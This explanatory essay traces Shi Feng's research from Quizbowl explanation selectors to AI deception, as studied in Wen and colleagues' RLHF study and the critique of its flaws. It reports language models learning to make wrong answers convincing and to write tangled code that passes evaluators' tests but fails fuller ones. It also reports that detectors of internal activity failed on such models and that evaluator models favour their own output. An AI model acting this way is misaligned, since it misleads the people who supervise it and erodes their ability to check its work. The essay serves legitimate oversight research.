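Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, offer a theoretical reason why better confidence scores could speed up such learning. In a yes-or-no decision where the person has five levels of confidence and the AI has twenty, a learner generally has to work out the best decision for each of the 100 combinations separately. But if "yes" becomes more likely whenever either confidence rises, the learner needs only five cut-offs, one for each level of the person's confidence. Using data from two experiments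 with people, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that an idealised learner could still benefit from this shortcut when the pattern held only approximately.

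## How did this work lead to Feng's research on AI that misleads people?

In the ethics statement of their 2022 preprint, Feng and Boyd-Graber raised the concern that an explanation can improve a player's score without accurately describing how the AI reached its guess. They used only post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method applied to a finished model, and no theory guarantees that these are accurate. Such explanations may look reasonable and help people even if they are unreliable. Feng and Boyd-Graber wrote that the explanations could just as well be called "persuasions or even deceptions", because the guess and its explanations together serve to persuade the player to agree. They therefore made no claims about the nature of the explanations and studied only their usefulness.

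The published version omits this passage, and its ethics statement instead covers review-board approval and fair pay. It does discuss alignment, which Feng and Boyd-Graber describe as the general problem of optimising human objectives. They present the selector as a step towards alignment because it maximises something the player wants, a good score, instead of a rough stand-in for it. They also suggest training the underlying model, not just the selector, to produce tailored explanations. A model that learns from people's responses may become more useful to them or merely more convincing, depending on what the training rewards.

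### From helping players to judging AI

In his doctoral dissertation, *Towards Human-AI Cooperation on Sequential Decision Making Problems* (2021), Feng aimed to make AI as useful to people as possible. He wrote that machine learning had traditionally treated people as rivals or teachers. He studied them as collaborators, first as flashcard learners and then as decision-makers who see explanations of an AI's predictions.

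By his 2023 job talk, Feng was asking how people can tell whether an AI's answer is true. Anyone can check that a flower in a photograph is yellow, so researchers can settle such questions by asking a crowd. But one of his slides shows an AI attributing the paper *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* to researchers at OpenAI. The paper came from Stanford, and a reader who doesn't already know this can't tell from the fluent answer alone that it is wrong. Another slide shows the Go program AlphaGo's famous move 37, whose merit became clear only more than a hundred moves later.

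Feng proposed treating explanation as a "truth-finding process" that gathers more information to help people evaluate AI output. He said this could be used to assess what an AI can do, to work with it, and to train future AIs. In the talk, he used the 2022 Quizbowl paper as an example of how AI can learn to explain better.

In the talk, Feng also explained why AI has to learn this. A common method treats a word as important if removing it changes the model's output a lot. In an example on Feng's slides, researchers keep deleting the words this method rates as unimportant until the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" is reduced to "did". The model still gives the same answer, and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91. Highlighting "did" wouldn't help a reader. Feng argued that people can't yet explain AI, so there are no good human examples to copy, and AI should instead learn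 from people's feedback on its explanations. He listed an explanation's persuasiveness among the things to model, along with its form and level of detail.

A 2024 talk announcement from George Mason University describes Feng's safety research as an extension of his work on human-AI collaboration, interpretability evaluation and adversarial robustness, so the Quizbowl studies are one of its several sources. The announcement lists his area as scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. Many of these methods use one AI to help people evaluate another.

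### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Feng and Boyd-Graber next helped test explanations written by a chatbot. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements to fool others. Each participant judged twenty claims, half of them true, and saw one of five displays. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, wrote its explanations from ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

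People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Wikipedia passages raised this to 73% and ChatGPT's explanation to 74%. The explanation looked like the better tool, because people needed about one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the passages. But the average hides a large difference between claims that ChatGPT got right and claims that it got wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
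|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. This is direct evidence of the over-reliance that the 2019 study could only infer from crowdworkers buzzing early. Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

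Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance, but people did worse on the claims it had originally judged correctly. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false statements. For example, one claim said that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, when he ranks fifth. ChatGPT's supporting explanation only repeated that he ranks third, and some participants believed it.

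When people caught a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave details of his death and burial that confirmed it. People would not have this clue if a model argued more consistently for its wrong answers.

Si and colleagues cite the 2022 Quizbowl paper when they suggest customising the evidence for each user and situation. One of their ideas is to show the explanation when it is likely to be right and the passages when it is likely to be wrong. If a system could always tell whether ChatGPT's explanation was right, and people behaved as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 0.78 × 87% + 0.22 × 54%, or 80%, which is six points better than always showing the explanation. The experiment had only sixteen people per display and used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker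 than current models, so its figures are not estimates of how people use AI now.

### Training on human approval

ChatGPT's explanations in that study did not adapt to the participants, but developers do train language models on people's judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model can learn to score it highly, and the language model can learn to produce it.

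Flattery is one known result. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a finding by Sharma and colleagues that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

Feng was the last author of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether RLHF also makes wrong answers harder to spot. The researchers tested two small models before and after training.

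The first model, a version of Llama 2, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second model, a version of DeepSeek Coder, wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

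Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in a similar task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate students who check a program with a few simple cases.

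| | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column shows the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The models' actual correctness barely improved. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

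RLHF made the reading model's arguments more consistent. Before, they sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which is the kind of clue that had helped participants in the fact-checking study. The model's invented evidence also became more convincing. RLHF made the programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

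Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had done this almost perfectly with a model they deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF-trained model, a similar detector did little better than guessing.

Another experiment rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the training had not rewarded persuasion.

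### A flaw in the reading experiment

The main objection concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the reading model. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the code cut the passages to a small fraction of their length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received no passage. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could reward little except persuasive argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

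They then gave both models the passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer setup but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or on other details of the setup.

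In a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues included the original researchers' reply that training software commonly cuts text short, and that withholding the passage imitates evaluators who lack time to check long documents. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to simulate hurried supervision, but that doesn't justify hiding most of it from the model that has to answer. The 2024 paper presents its setup as standard practice but doesn't mention either choice.

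The critique doesn't refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so they don't know how often people would accept the corrected model's remaining errors. They also found that the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

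The programming result is therefore the stronger one, though its reward came from two easy tests, not human ratings. Wen and colleagues found that this reward agreed with their evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). Together, the experiments show that training on a flawed reward can produce errors that careful people miss. They don't show how often standard RLHF does this, especially in today's much more capable models. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk but dispute the size of the reported effects.

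### One wrong answer, scored two ways

The Quizbowl selector and an RLHF-trained model both learn from how people respond to AI output. Neither paper compares the two systems, but their designs imply an important difference. Suppose the AI guesses *Don Giovanni*, another Mozart opera, halfway through the *Magic Flute* question. The screen shows a passage about Mozart with several matching words highlighted, and it looks convincing.

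If a Quizbowl player believes the guess and buzzes, the selector receives an expected-wins score of 0, because *Don Giovanni* is not the answer. If an RLHF evaluator believes the same guess, the evaluator approves it. Counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the two systems receive these rewards:

| What the person does | Selector's reward | Reward for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Believes *Don Giovanni* | 0 | 1 |
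| Rejects it and answers *The Magic Flute* | 0.3 | 0 |

The selector loses 0.3 when the player accepts a wrong guess, so it becomes less likely to choose that display again. Under RLHF, the model gains a point when it persuades someone of a wrong answer, so it becomes more likely to produce similar arguments.

Scoring the selector against the correct answer only partly prevents it from choosing misleading explanations. Suppose a display persuades the player to buzz halfway through the question with the AI's guess, whatever it is. Under the expected wins metric, buzzing halfway scores better than waiting for certainty if the guess has more than a one-in-six chance of being right, so the selector could favour this purely persuasive display even if most of the AI's guesses were wrong. Its explanations could still be the "persuasions" that the preprint warned about. But the selector gets no reward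 for a wrong answer, whereas X-Selector, whose goal was agreement with the AI, could meet that goal by leading users into bad trades.

This protection exists because someone wrote down the answer before the game began. A new scientific argument or a long custom program has no prewritten answer to check against. Developers could ask experts to check each output without a time limit, but Wen and colleagues consider that too expensive for large-scale training, and the experts may not know the answer to the hardest tasks either. Training then has to rely on what evaluators believe.

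Approval is also a poor way to detect the problem because it can rise whether the model is improving or becoming more persuasive. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled just like other evaluators. Wen and colleagues could measure the effect only because they had chosen tasks with known answers. In his 2025 slides, *Ensuring Human Supervision for AIs of Tomorrow*, Feng contrasts an attentive supervisor with a careless one, presents deception as a consequence of flawed supervision, and proposes AI-assisted supervision as a response.

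But AI assistants have biases of their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to prefer news summaries they had written over others. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better or worse, the preference rose or fell with that ability, which suggests but does not prove that recognition contributes to the bias. Feng now leads a group at George Washington University, and profiles of him by Schmidt Sciences, one of his funders, and MATS, a research training programme, both give his current focus as deception and collusion. The funder Coefficient Giving awarded his lab $820,000 as part of a two-year project with Kianté Brantley of Harvard, according to the university's article *New Research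 Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026). In the article, Feng calls the misleading outputs of RLHF-trained models "strategic behavior", which is a stronger claim than the 2024 experiments support. He plans to develop public benchmarks and structured ways for people to work with AI to detect deception. He wants the methods to work on misbehaviour that emerges unintentionally as well as on test cases that researchers have engineered.
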